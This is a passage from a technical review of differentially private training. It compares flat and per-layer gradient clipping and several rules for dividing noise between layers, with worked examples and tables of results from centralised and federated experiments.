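and therefore λ = σ² · ΣC_i√D_i. This is the formula in the table. Replacing D_k with any other weight w_k in the same argument produces the other four rules.

The next table applies the rules to the network whose layers have 100 and 10,000 parameters, with σ = 1. The first three columns of numbers use a threshold of 1 in both layers. The last column raises the small layer's threshold to 2 to distinguish rules that give the same results when the thresholds are equal.

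| Rule | Variance, small layer | Variance, large layer | Total noise | Total with thresholds 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 2 | 20,200 | 50,500 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 20,200 | 20,800 |
| Size-adjusted | 101 | 1.01 | 20,200 | 50,500 |
| Least total noise | 11 | 1.1 | 12,100 | 14,400 |
| SNR-consistent | 11 | 1.1 | 12,100 | 15,400 |

With equal thresholds, the least-total-noise rule adds 40% less noise than uniform noise at the same guarantee, which makes the noise vector 23% shorter. The reduction comes from the large layer. Uniform noise gives each layer half the budget. From that split, moving one percentage point of the budget from the small layer to the large one adds about 4 to the small layer's total noise and removes about 390 from the large layer's. Moving more of the budget keeps reducing the total noise until the small layer's share has fallen to 1/11.

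Giving the large layer even more of the budget gains little, because its variance can't fall below 1, the level it would have with the whole budget. The size-adjusted rule lowers the large layer's variance from 1.1 to 1.01 but raises the small layer's from 11 to 101. The rule's total noise variance is the same as that of uniform noise for any thresholds, because both equal σ² · D · ΣC_k².

### When uniform noise is already the least

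Uniform noise has a total of σ² · (ΣC_k²)(ΣD_k), and the lowest possible total is σ² · (ΣC_k√D_k)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two are equal only if every threshold is proportional to the square root of its layer's size, which is the size-based threshold rule described earlier. An engineer who uses that rule with uniform noise can't reduce the total by dividing the noise differently.

In the two-layer network, size-based thresholds with the same total sensitivity of √2 are about 0.14 and 1.41. Uniform noise again has a variance of 2 in both layers and a total of 20,200, but now no other division of the noise gives a lower total. Equal thresholds allow a total of 12,100 only because they clip the large layer's gradients at 1 instead of 1.41. Cutting that layer's threshold almost to zero would lower the minimum total to about 200, but would also remove nearly all the signal from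 99% of the parameters. An engineer can therefore use total noise to compare allocations for given thresholds, but not to choose the thresholds.

With equal thresholds, the reduction in total noise depends on how much the layers differ in size. For the 21 weight matrices of a standard ResNet-18, the least-total-noise rule would add a little over 40% less noise than the uniform rule, about the same reduction as in the two-layer example. The reduction could be larger in a network with many small layers and one very large one, but it cannot exceed a factor of K.

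### Whether the least noise is best for accuracy

Minimising total noise has some theoretical support. In *AdaCliP*, Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues (2019) use a convergence bound for gradient descent that contains the total variance of the noisy gradient and a bias term. They then find the noise level for each coordinate that minimises the total variance. In place of thresholds they use s_i, the standard deviation of the gradients in coordinate i, and they limit how often clipping occurs. The best noise variance for a coordinate is proportional to s_i.

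Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 9. The table shows the noise variance in each, with the other constants set to 1.

| Noise level | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 82 | 82 | 164 |
| Proportional to s_i | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Proportional to √s_i | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*PLAN* (2023), on private estimation of averages, explains that the square-root rule has an advantage because uniform noise is excessive where the data varies little, and fully proportional noise is excessive where it varies a lot. Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, prove that the rule is close to the best possible for this task. If the data's covariance is known and error is measured as Euclidean distance, no private method can use many fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. When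 the data varies much in only a few directions, the number of samples needed depends on those directions rather than on the total number of dimensions.

However, the best division depends on how error is measured. In *PLAN*, the noise level is proportional to s_i^(2/(p+2)), where p specifies the norm used to measure error. For Euclidean distance, p = 2, so the noise level is proportional to the square root of s_i. As p increases, the largest single error counts for more and the best noise levels become nearly uniform.

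Training a network differs from estimating an average because the goal is a low loss rather than an accurate gradient. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, to analyse how much each private training step improves the loss. To second order, the noise in one step raises the expected loss in proportion to Σ_k T_kσ_k², where σ_k² is the noise variance per parameter in layer k and T_k is the sum of the curvatures along that layer's individual parameters. Minimising total noise therefore minimises this increase in loss only if the average curvature per parameter is the same in every layer.

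In the two-layer network with equal thresholds, let the average curvature be 1 in the large layer and h in the small one. The harm is 2 × (100h + 10,000) under uniform noise and 11 × 100h + 1.1 × 10,000 under the least-total-noise rule. The two are equal at h = 10, and above that uniform noise does less harm despite its higher total. At h = 100, the least-total-noise rule does about three times as much harm as uniform noise. Tomihari and Sato found that curvature differs between blocks of a transformer, so this is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one, although the size of the effect depends on the network.

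Noise also does harm after the step in which it is added. It moves the model to a different point, which changes the next gradient by an amount that depends on the Hessian (*Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, 2025).

One response is to fit the noise to the curvature of the loss instead of minimising the total noise. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) rescales gradients using the Fisher information matrix, which measures curvature, then clips them, adds equal noise in every direction and maps the result back. This leaves little noise in directions where the loss curves sharply and a lot where it is flat. The privacy accounting is the same as for DP-SGD, as long as the curvature estimate doesn't expose private data.

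Experiments also suggest that total noise doesn't fully predict accuracy. Pichapati and colleagues added momentum, which averages gradients over steps, to private training on handwritten digits. This reduced the noise in each step but didn't make the models more accurate. A study by He and colleagues compared uniform noise, equal shares and the size-adjusted rule, each tuned separately, when fine-tuning a language model to classify film reviews. Accuracy was similar for all three, though slightly higher with uniform noise.

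The model's task can also matter. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) warns that moving noise into a language model's intermediate layers would probably make it state more falsehoods, because those layers help it recall facts. The paper bases this prediction on where the signal was strongest and did not test such a method.

### What the signal-to-noise ratio measures

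Tan and colleagues' objection to the least-total-noise rule is that it leaves layers with very different signal-to-noise ratios. They define the ratio for layer k, in squared lengths, as

SNR_k = C_k² / (D_kσ_k²)

The signal here is the clipping threshold, not the gradient. Substituting the formula for layer noise, σ_k² = σ²C_k²/p_k, makes even the threshold drop out:

SNR_k = p_k / (σ²D_k)

At a given privacy level, the ratio depends only on the layer's size and its share of the budget, not on what the layer is learning.

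A percentage point of budget adds 100 times as much to the sum of these ratios in the layer of 100 parameters as in the layer of 10,000. Maximising the sum would therefore give the smallest layer the whole budget, and every other layer would need infinite noise. Tan and colleagues use this result to show that small layers gain more signal-to-noise ratio from the same amount of budget.

The SNR-consistent rule keeps every layer's share above zero by minimising the sum of the inverse signal-to-noise ratios, σ² · ΣD_k/p_k, which becomes infinite if any share falls to zero. The minimum gives each layer a share proportional to √D_k. Despite its name, the rule doesn't equalise the ratios. In the two-layer network, the small layer's ratio is still ten times the large layer's, compared with a hundred times under equal shares. The size-adjusted rule does equalise them, but it gives small layers very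 small shares.

The SNR-consistent rule also depends on what the engineer counts as a layer. Suppose the engineer divides the large layer into 100 groups of 100 parameters, each with a threshold of 0.1. This changes neither the total sensitivity nor the noise under the uniform, size-adjusted and least-total-noise rules. Under the SNR-consistent rule, however, the small layer's share falls from 1/11 to 1/101 and its noise variance rises from 11 to 101, even though the layer itself is unchanged. Equal shares have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues merge each layer's weights and biases into one group, but the theory doesn't require this.

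Using the threshold as the signal can rank the layers in the wrong order. The actual signal is the sum of the clipped gradients over the batch, which is short if few examples reach the threshold or if their gradients point in different directions. Suppose the sum has length 30 in the small layer and 300 in the large one. The table compares the ratios in squared lengths.

| Noise | Ratio from the actual gradient, small layer | Ratio from the actual gradient, large layer |
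|---|---|---|
| SNR-consistent (variances 11 and 1.1) | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Uniform (variance 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under the SNR-consistent rule, the small layer's signal-to-noise ratio is ten times the large layer's by Tan and colleagues' definition, but its true ratio, measured from the actual gradient, is only a tenth of the large layer's. Uniform noise makes the true ratios equal and also minimises the sum of their inverses.

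In real training, the clipping threshold can be far from the signal. Shanmugam and colleagues used the same threshold, ε and number of passes over the data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of training images. With large batches, as described earlier, the ratio they measured was far higher on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. A ratio based on the threshold would be almost the same for both.

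Signal strength also varies within a model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports signal-to-noise ratios for small trainable matrices added to a language model's attention layers. The ratios were highest for value matrices in the early to middle layers and much lower for query matrices, and they fell during fine-tuning as the gradients shrank. Each of the five rules would give a query matrix and a value matrix the same noise if their sizes and thresholds were equal, and would keep that noise constant as the gradients shrank.

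An engineer could estimate the signal from the noisy gradients of earlier steps without weakening the privacy guarantee. Single steps are often mostly noise, so the estimate would need to average over many of them. Tan and colleagues don't do this. In their accuracy tests, their rule did at least as well as the other layer-wise rules. Those tests compare the results of training, so they don't depend on this definition of signal.

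### Dividing protection by measured leakage

Meng and colleagues have a different goal, which is to protect the layers whose outputs are easiest to attack. As described earlier, they keep the noise uniform and give the more exposed layers less of the clipped gradient. The method has five steps:

1. Before private training, train a "shadow" model with the same architecture on public data.
2. For each layer, train an attack that uses the layer's output to tell whether an example was in the shadow model's training set. Record its error rate, E_k.
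3. At each step of private training, divide each example's gradient length in layer k by the length of its whole gradient after flat clipping. The average over the batch is the layer's starting weight.
4. Multiply the starting weight by E_k^r, where r controls how strongly leakage counts. Rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1.
5. Give each example's gradient in layer k a length of w_k times the clipped length of the whole gradient, keeping its direction within the layer.

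The flat threshold C, the noise multiplier σ and the noise on each parameter stay fixed. A layer that leaks more has a lower E_k and therefore a lower weight, so its signal is smaller relative to the same noise.

If the weights were public constants, this would be the uniform rule with thresholds C_k = w_kC, and layer k's budget share would be w_k². Suppose a network has two layers with equal starting weights and attack error rates of 40.4% and 26.9%, the rates for the first and eighth layers of the CIFAR-10 network. With r = 3, the value used for that network, the first layer's weight is 3.4 times the second's, so their budget shares are 92% and 8%. The method moves most of the privacy loss into the layer where the attack has the higher error rate, without reducing the total.

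Estimating the risk uses none of the privacy budget because it requires only public data. The choice of public data seems to matter little. Error rates for the CIFAR-10 network differed by less than one percentage point across four shadow datasets, which included handwritten digits and faces. However, Meng and colleagues measure each attack's error on the same examples they used to train it, so the attacks may do worse on new examples.

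The starting weights weaken privacy because they are calculated from the private batch without noise. The reported guarantees (ε = 5 for MNIST and ε = 8 for the other datasets) are therefore unproven. Calculating these weights from public data also would fix this.

The next table gives the attack's accuracy with ordinary DP-SGD and with the weighted layers. In every case the attack was strongest at the deepest layer tested.

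| Network and data | Deepest layer, DP-SGD | Deepest layer, weighted | First layer, DP-SGD | First layer, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 70.9% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 64.7% | 61.8% | 49.7% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16, photographs of faces | 68.5% | 65.6% | 57.1% | 60.6% |

The strongest attack weakened by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, while the attack on the first layer strengthened by 1.1 to 3.5. This trade-off makes sense if an attacker can choose which layer's output to see, because the weakest layer then determines the risk. It does little to protect someone whose data is exposed through the first layer. Meng and colleagues say test accuracy is preserved, but they count any result within two percentage points of the best competing method as equal.

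Raising r shifts more noise to the most exposed layers. This lowers test accuracy because those layers are usually near the output and matter a lot for prediction. On CIFAR-10, r = 5 reduced the strongest attack's success rate to 66.9%. The attack on the first layer then succeeded 60.9% of the time, slightly more often than the 59.6% for the same attack on a model trained without privacy protection.

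## Which does better in centralised training?

When one organisation holds all the training data, flat clipping usually gives a more accurate model at the same ε than per-layer clipping with fixed thresholds. Per-layer clipping with adaptive thresholds has roughly matched flat clipping, but researchers have tested it on only a few tasks. Engineers sometimes choose per-layer clipping because it needs less memory and suits models split between several processors.

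### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

He et al. ran the first controlled comparison. Earlier work had reported lower accuracy for per-layer clipping, but poor tuning might have been the cause, so they tuned both methods. They trained an image classifier with 2.8 million parameters from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on SST-2, film reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The ε of the adaptive methods includes the privacy loss from estimating the thresholds.

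| Clipping | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | SST-2, ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, fixed | 44.7% | 63.1% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Flat, adaptive | – | – | – | – | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Per layer, fixed | – | 60.6% | – | 67.8% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Per layer, adaptive | 48.6% | 63.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 92.0% | 92.4% |

Fixed per-layer thresholds did worse than flat clipping in every test. Another table in the paper gives slightly lower scores for fixed flat clipping on SST-2, 91.0% and 91.7%, but the ranking is the same. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this on CIFAR-10, because the team tried up to eight combinations of threshold and learning rate for per-layer clipping and only two learning rates for flat clipping. At ε = 3, though, the best total threshold was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

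Adaptive thresholds closed the gap on both tasks. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive method finished within 0.6 points of flat clipping at three of the four privacy levels and 3.9 points ahead at ε = 1. The small differences mean little because the team chose settings by test-set accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same test set. This favours the method with more settings to choose from, and the adaptive method had six combinations to flat clipping's two. The lead at ε = 1 is probably too large to come from this alone, but flat clipping was tried with only two learning rates, and neither may have suited so much noise.

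On SST-2, an adaptive threshold improved flat clipping by 0.6 to 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant but put it slightly ahead of adaptive per-layer clipping. This comparison is uninformative on CIFAR-10, where the team rescaled the thresholds to a fixed total, so a single threshold could not adapt. When adaptive per-layer clipping beats flat clipping with a fixed threshold, then, some of the benefit may come from adapting the thresholds rather than from treating layers separately.

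This matters for another of their experiments, which compared adaptive per-layer clipping with fixed flat clipping on SST-2 after 3, 10, 20 and 30 passes over the data. With RoBERTa-base, the per-layer method did better after every number of passes and at both privacy levels, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. With RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, each method did better in four of the eight comparisons.

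The results for text generation were similarly mixed. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on two datasets, E2E and DART, to turn tables of facts into sentences. They measured BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written sentences.

| Clipping | E2E, ε = 3 | E2E, ε = 8 | DART, ε = 3 | DART, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 61.5 | 63.2 | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Per layer, adaptive | 61.1 | 63.4 | 31.9 | 34.2 |

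The flat scores come from an earlier paper, whose method had been tuned extensively on E2E. He and colleagues matched its batch sizes and number of passes over the data, but the comparison is still between two teams' experiments.

Differences of less than a point are hard to interpret in private training because the added noise makes results vary more from run to run. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, re-tested 11 techniques for private image classification. They reproduced the original result for all 11, but only seven kept their full advantage on new datasets or network designs. They warn that one lucky run can look like a new record. The experiments of He and colleagues therefore show that adaptive per-layer clipping is about as accurate as flat clipping on these tasks, but not that it is better.

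### More groups, lower accuracy

Bu and colleagues compared more parameter groupings. They fine-tuned vision transformers on five image datasets with flat clipping, with one group per layer, and with one group per parameter tensor. The last option separates a layer's weights from its biases, which doubles the number of groups. The table shows accuracy at ε = 2.

| Data | Small model, flat | Per layer | Per tensor | Large model, flat | Per layer | Per tensor |
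|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.94% | 96.60% | 96.34% | 98.68% | 98.37% | 98.24% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.28% | 90.42% | 89.04% | 93.27% | 92.61% | 91.48% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89.57% | 87.18% | 80.77% | 91.81% | 89.87% | 85.28% |
| Food-101 | 73.45% | 65.21% | 59.42% | 82.29% | 77.89% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.58% | 71.93% | 63.24% | 89.59% | 83.70% | 76.66% |

Flat clipping did better in every row of the table. Per-layer clipping scored less than a point lower on the two datasets with ten classes, but between 4 and 11 points lower on the two with about a hundred. A weaker signal may be part of the reason, since Shanmugam and colleagues measured a much lower signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when they used large batches.

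Intermediate groupings fell between the extremes. On CIFAR-100, the small model scored 81.8% with two equal groups, 80.5% with four and 79.2% with six. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, offers a "per-layer" option, but according to Bu and colleagues, version 1.3 clips each tensor separately. An engineer who tests that option may therefore underestimate how well per-layer clipping performs.

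Bu and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as the model grows and as the privacy guarantee weakens. On CIFAR-100, per-layer clipping lowered the small model's accuracy by 10.7 points at ε = 2 and 4.5 at ε = 8, and the large model's by 5.9 and 2.0. The trend with ε doesn't hold everywhere. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of He and colleagues, the drop in accuracy from fixed per-layer thresholds grew from 2.5 points at ε = 3 to 6.1 at ε = 8. They trained their network from scratch, while Bu and colleagues started with pretrained transformers. A weaker guarantee allows less noise, so the distortion from clipping may have become the main obstacle for the network trained from scratch, while the pretrained ones were already close to their best possible accuracy.

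One grouping, which divided the small transformer into two unequal groups, beat flat clipping by a point of accuracy on Food-101 at both privacy levels. With the large model, the same approach was less accurate than flat clipping on all five datasets at ε = 2 and on four of the five at ε = 8, and it was only 0.02 points ahead on the fifth. Bu and colleagues also report the large model's CIFAR-100 accuracy for five positions of the boundary between the groups, and their main results use the highest of the five. Choosing the boundary by test accuracy makes unequal groups look somewhat better than they are.

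### Did untuned thresholds cause the losses?

Bu and colleagues used automatic clipping in every per-layer run, with the same threshold of 1/√M for each of the M groups. They did not tune the relative sizes of the thresholds or adapt them during training. The large losses on CIFAR-100 therefore apply to one simple version of per-layer clipping, and adaptive thresholds might have reduced them.

Bu and colleagues doubt this, citing the SST-2 comparison described earlier. But SST-2 is a poor test, because their fixed thresholds lost so little accuracy there that adaptive ones had little to recover. With RoBERTa-large, the fixed thresholds scored 0.6 points below flat clipping after 30 passes, while the adaptive method of He and colleagues scored 0.1 below their own flat clipping. CIFAR-100 would be a better test, because the small transformer lost more than ten points there, but neither team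 tested adaptive thresholds on it.

Results for GPT-2 large seem to contradict the general pattern. On E2E at ε = 3, Bu and colleagues report BLEU scores of 64.2 for flat clipping, 64.9 for per-layer clipping and 65.2 for clipping with one group for each of the model's 36 blocks. At ε = 8 the scores are 64.6, 66.4 and 66.9. The flat scores come from their earlier paper on automatic clipping, and the others come from new runs.

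Differences between the two sets of runs could explain the reversal. At ε = 8, even per-tensor clipping, the weakest method in the image experiments, scored higher than flat clipping, at 65.0. Among the new runs, accuracy fell as the number of groups rose, as it usually did for images, so a new flat run with the same settings might have scored highest.

Which method does better also depends on the measure. For GPT-2 medium at ε = 3, flat clipping scored two points higher on BLEU, but per-layer clipping did better on three other measures of text quality.

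### Dividing the noise differently

Almost all the experiments so far used uniform noise. Tan and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and changed only how the noise was divided, which separates the effect of noise from that of clipping. They trained small convolutional networks at ε = 3 on CIFAR-10 and two easier datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

| Thresholds | Noise | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
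|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Uniform | 98.24% | 86.41% | 59.30% |
| Equal per layer | Uniform | 98.16% | 85.53% | 57.44% |
| Equal per layer | Size-adjusted | 98.13% | 85.58% | 56.14% |
| Equal per layer | SNR-consistent | 98.34% | 86.23% | 58.35% |
| Medians per layer | Uniform | 98.17% | 86.29% | 57.55% |
| Medians per layer | SNR-consistent | 98.49% | 86.81% | 58.19% |

With equal thresholds, the SNR-consistent rule improved on uniform noise by 0.2 points on MNIST, 0.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 this recovered about half of what per-layer clipping had lost. The improvement is uncertain, since the standard deviations of the two CIFAR-10 scores were 1.6 and 1.8 points. It also isn't evidence that the SNR-consistent rule is better than the least-total-noise rule, because the two are identical when thresholds are equal.

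Flat clipping remained the most accurate method on CIFAR-10, at 59.30% against 58.35% for the best per-layer result. Tan and colleagues suggest that better tuning of the threshold and learning rate might close this gap. That is plausible, because He and colleagues needed much lower total thresholds for per-layer clipping than for flat clipping. The table also reports each method's highest test accuracy, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

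Per-layer clipping had its largest lead over flat clipping on MNIST when it used median thresholds, and on Fashion-MNIST it led only with them. These runs have no valid privacy guarantee, because the thresholds are median gradient lengths computed from the private data without added noise. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and use the medians only to compare ways of dividing the noise. The accuracies of 98.49% on MNIST and 86.81% on Fashion-MNIST therefore don't show that per-layer clipping beats flat clipping at ε = 3. With equal thresholds, which have a valid guarantee, the SNR-consistent rule was 0.1 points ahead of flat clipping on MNIST and 0.2 points behind it on Fashion-MNIST.

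The comparison between the two kinds of threshold has a further problem. Tan and colleagues say they fix the total sensitivity S, but their formula divides each median by the sum of the medians:

C_k = S · m_k / Σ m_i

Here m_k is the median gradient length in layer k. With medians of 3 and 4 and S = 1, the thresholds are 0.43 and 0.57, and the total sensitivity is √(0.43² + 0.57²) ≈ 0.71. Equal thresholds would give a total of 1. The difference grows with the number of layers. If all K layers had the same median, for example, the total would be S/√K. Any benefit from using the medians could therefore come from the lower total rather than from better proportions between layers.

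### A large gain with almost no privacy

*Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger improvement. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 66.66% accuracy with adaptive layer-wise clipping and 46.35% with flat clipping. Both runs used batch clipping, which averages the gradients of a whole batch and then clips the average. This lets the network use batch normalisation, which mixes information between the examples in a batch and so doesn't fit with clipping each example's gradient separately.

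The method sets the thresholds from public data, and the team set aside a tenth of CIFAR-10 for this purpose. It measures the average gradient length in each layer, gives the layer with the longest gradients a threshold of C, and gives the other layers proportionally smaller thresholds. The thresholds reveal nothing about the private examples, so they avoid the flaw in the median rule.

The layer-wise run had a weaker privacy guarantee, though. Both runs used σ = 0.01875, but the layer-wise method applied it to each layer's own threshold. With 62 layers, the true noise multiplier for the whole model is σ/√62, about eight times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues point this out and repeat the flat run with the noise reduced to match. Layer-wise clipping still did better, according to their graph.

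Even this repeat may not be fair to flat clipping. The layer-wise method allows a single layer's gradient to have length C, while flat clipping limits the entire gradient to C. With the same learning rate, flat clipping may have taken much shorter steps. A fair test would tune the threshold or learning rate separately for flat clipping.

The experiment provides little evidence about useful levels of privacy. Its noise multiplier, 0.01875/√62, is about 0.0024, which gives an ε of roughly 90,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a single release with every example in the batch. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that noise this low gives no useful guarantee. When they raised σ to 0.5, again before dividing by √62, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 20%.

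Batch clipping makes low noise necessary. When DP-SGD clips each of 64 examples separately, their sum can have length 64C, while the noise has to hide only one example's contribution. Batch clipping clips the average instead, which limits the whole signal to C, but replacing one example can still change the clipped average by as much as 2C. The noise therefore can't be any lower, and the method loses the main benefit of large batches.

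### Memory and speed

Private training has often been far slower than ordinary training, by 10 to 30 times for one pass over the data according to Bao and Bindschaedler. The simplest implementation also uses a lot of memory because it stores a separate gradient for every example. For RoBERTa-base, with four bytes per parameter, each gradient takes about half a gigabyte, so a batch of 40 needs about 20 gigabytes for gradients alone.

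The gradient of a layer's weights depends on two things, the layer's inputs and the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs. If an example is a text of T tokens, with input vectors a_t and output gradients b_t, the squared length of its weight gradient is

‖Σ_t a_t b_tᵀ‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s·a_t)(b_s·b_t)

A program can calculate the norm of each example's gradient in a layer without building the gradient itself. With per-layer clipping, it can then immediately work out how much to shrink each example's contribution, add the clipped contributions together, discard the output gradients and move on to the next layer.

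With flat clipping, the program has to wait for the clipping factors until backpropagation finishes. It has three options:

- store every example's gradient, which takes the most memory
- run backpropagation a second time with the factors now known, as a method called ghost clipping does
- keep the output gradients of every layer until the factors are ready, as a method called book-keeping does

He and colleagues compared their per-layer method with the first two options. It used about as much memory as ordinary training and generally ran more than 1.4 times as fast as flat clipping with stored gradients. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on E2E, it also reached a lower test loss than either alternative in the same time. These savings depend on clipping during backpropagation. At the time, the "per-layer" option in Opacus lost them because it stored every gradient before clipping.

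Bu and colleagues dispute the speed advantage of per-layer clipping. They used book-keeping for every grouping and found almost no difference in speed between flat and per-layer clipping. The tests by He and colleagues did not include flat clipping with book-keeping, so the two results are compatible. Per-layer clipping is faster than older implementations of flat clipping, but not necessarily newer ones.

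Smaller groups still use less memory, because book-keeping has to hold the output gradients of a whole group. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Flat clipping had a peak memory use of 15.8 gigabytes and reached 86.9% accuracy, while non-private training needed 11.6 gigabytes. Splitting the model into two groups reduced the peak to 11.9 gigabytes, with an accuracy of 85.7%. Moving the boundary between the two groups gave a peak of 13.4 gigabytes and an accuracy of 86.4%. Two groups can save nearly as much memory as one group per layer, with slightly lower accuracy than flat clipping.

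For the large vision transformer on CIFAR-100, flat clipping needed only 15% more memory than non-private training. The best two-group split cut that extra memory by more than half but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. These results give little reason to split the model unless memory is the limiting factor.

In some models, a program also can't clip every layer immediately. Many language models use one matrix both to read in tokens and to score the next token. Backpropagation adds to that matrix's gradient at the beginning and again at the end, so the program can't clip it until both parts are ready. The problem also affects other fast methods. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that they typically assume the gradient's length can be calculated group by group.

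Recent work has looked for ways to save memory without changing the clipping. The formula for gradient length needs T² products for each example, which takes a lot of memory and computation for long texts. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and Gupta, 2026) instead estimates the length from random samples and adjusts the privacy accounting for the error. This method matched the standard method's performance when fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on long texts, with much less memory and computation. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) projects the gradients into a smaller space. If such methods work widely, saving memory will become a weaker reason to accept the accuracy loss from per-layer clipping.

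### Models split between processors

The practical case for per-layer clipping is stronger when a model is too large for one processor. Such a model can be trained with pipeline parallelism, where each processor holds consecutive layers. The software divides a batch into small pieces and sends them through one after another, so different processors can work on different pieces at the same time.

Flat clipping interrupts this process because no processor can clip an example's gradient until it has received that example's gradient lengths from all the others. Sending the lengths takes little communication, but each processor has to hold its unclipped gradients while it waits, move them to slower memory and back, or calculate them again.

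He and colleagues avoided this by using per-device clipping, in which each processor clips its own part of the gradient, when they fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Their model learned to summarise conversations from fewer than 15,000 examples, and five passes over the data took 15 hours.

The table compares GPT-3 with the largest GPT-2 model, which was fine-tuned using LoRA and flat clipping. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries.

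| Model and clipping | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, flat | 6.8 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3, per device | 35.7 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 45.9 |

At ε = 1, the private GPT-3 did better than GPT-2 trained without privacy. It also beat the original GPT-3, which scored 34.2 with four examples in its prompt. Private fine-tuning can therefore work well at this scale. But the team didn't fine-tune GPT-3 with flat clipping, so we can't tell whether per-device clipping reduced accuracy. GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 could come entirely from its size and pretraining.

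Other ways of splitting a model make flat clipping easier. He et al. mention one that divides the parameters themselves between processors, but in 2022 its open-source versions generally didn't support fine-tuning methods such as LoRA.

Flat clipping is still used for language models small enough to avoid these difficulties. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned four models labelled 1B or 2B (one or two billion parameters) and clipped each example's whole gradient at 1. One of the four was VaultGemma, a version of Google's Gemma that its developers trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining, not just during fine-tuning (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025).

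## Which does better in federated learning?

In federated learning, the better choice seems to depend on the model. On small networks, flat clipping has done about as well as per-layer clipping or slightly better. On a large speech recogniser, per-layer clipping reduced errors by about a third with the same privacy guarantee. Several teams report gains from dividing the noise more finely, but few of those results allow a comparison at equal privacy.

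### A small language model

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) introduced both kinds of clipping for user-level privacy in *Learning Differentially Private Language Models Without Losing Accuracy*, an earlier version of their Reddit paper. They suggested that a separate threshold for each layer might suit deep networks better, because updates to different layers can differ greatly in length.

Their next-word predictor had only 1.35 million parameters. Each user contributed exactly 1,600 words, which the client processed in 20 small batches before returning its update. They first tried a range of thresholds without noise, using 100 users per round. With a total threshold between 10 and 20, neither kind of clipping slowed training much, and flat clipping did slightly better. They then fixed the total at 20 and added noise. Noise of 0.024 on each parameter did almost no harm early in training,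 but later anything above about 0.012 slowed progress.

The experiments also give some evidence against the idea that uniform noise is especially harmful in large layers. The model's table of word vectors held 960,000 of its parameters. When the team tripled the vocabulary, which also tripled the size of the table, the same threshold and noise level still worked.

McMahan and colleagues recommend finding a suitable clipping threshold and a tolerable noise level in runs that use few users and little computation. The privacy target then determines the number of users per round. For example, a threshold of 20 and noise of 0.012 require 20/0.012 ≈ 1,667 users for σ = 1. They also suggest lowering the threshold and the noise together as training progresses, which leaves the privacy loss per round unchanged. After 4,885 rounds, switching to a threshold of 7.9 and noise of 0.0048 improved on the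 original settings. They don't recommend per-layer clipping over flat clipping.

### A large speech recogniser

Per-layer clipping did much better on a larger network. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023), Pelikan, Azam and colleagues trained a transformer with about 250 million parameters. They began with a model trained without privacy on 100 hours of speech, which got 61.2% of words wrong on the new recordings. They then trained it on data from 34,753 speakers, treating each speaker as a client. Each round used about 1,024 clients, and each client took ten local steps.

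The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong on test data. Every run used the same total threshold of 0.01 and uniform noise, so the two kinds of clipping have the same privacy guarantee in each row.

| Noise multiplier | Flat | Per layer, equal | Per layer, size-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 19.1% | – |
| 0.001 | 26.7% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| 0.003 | 31.1% | 21.2% | 20.4% |
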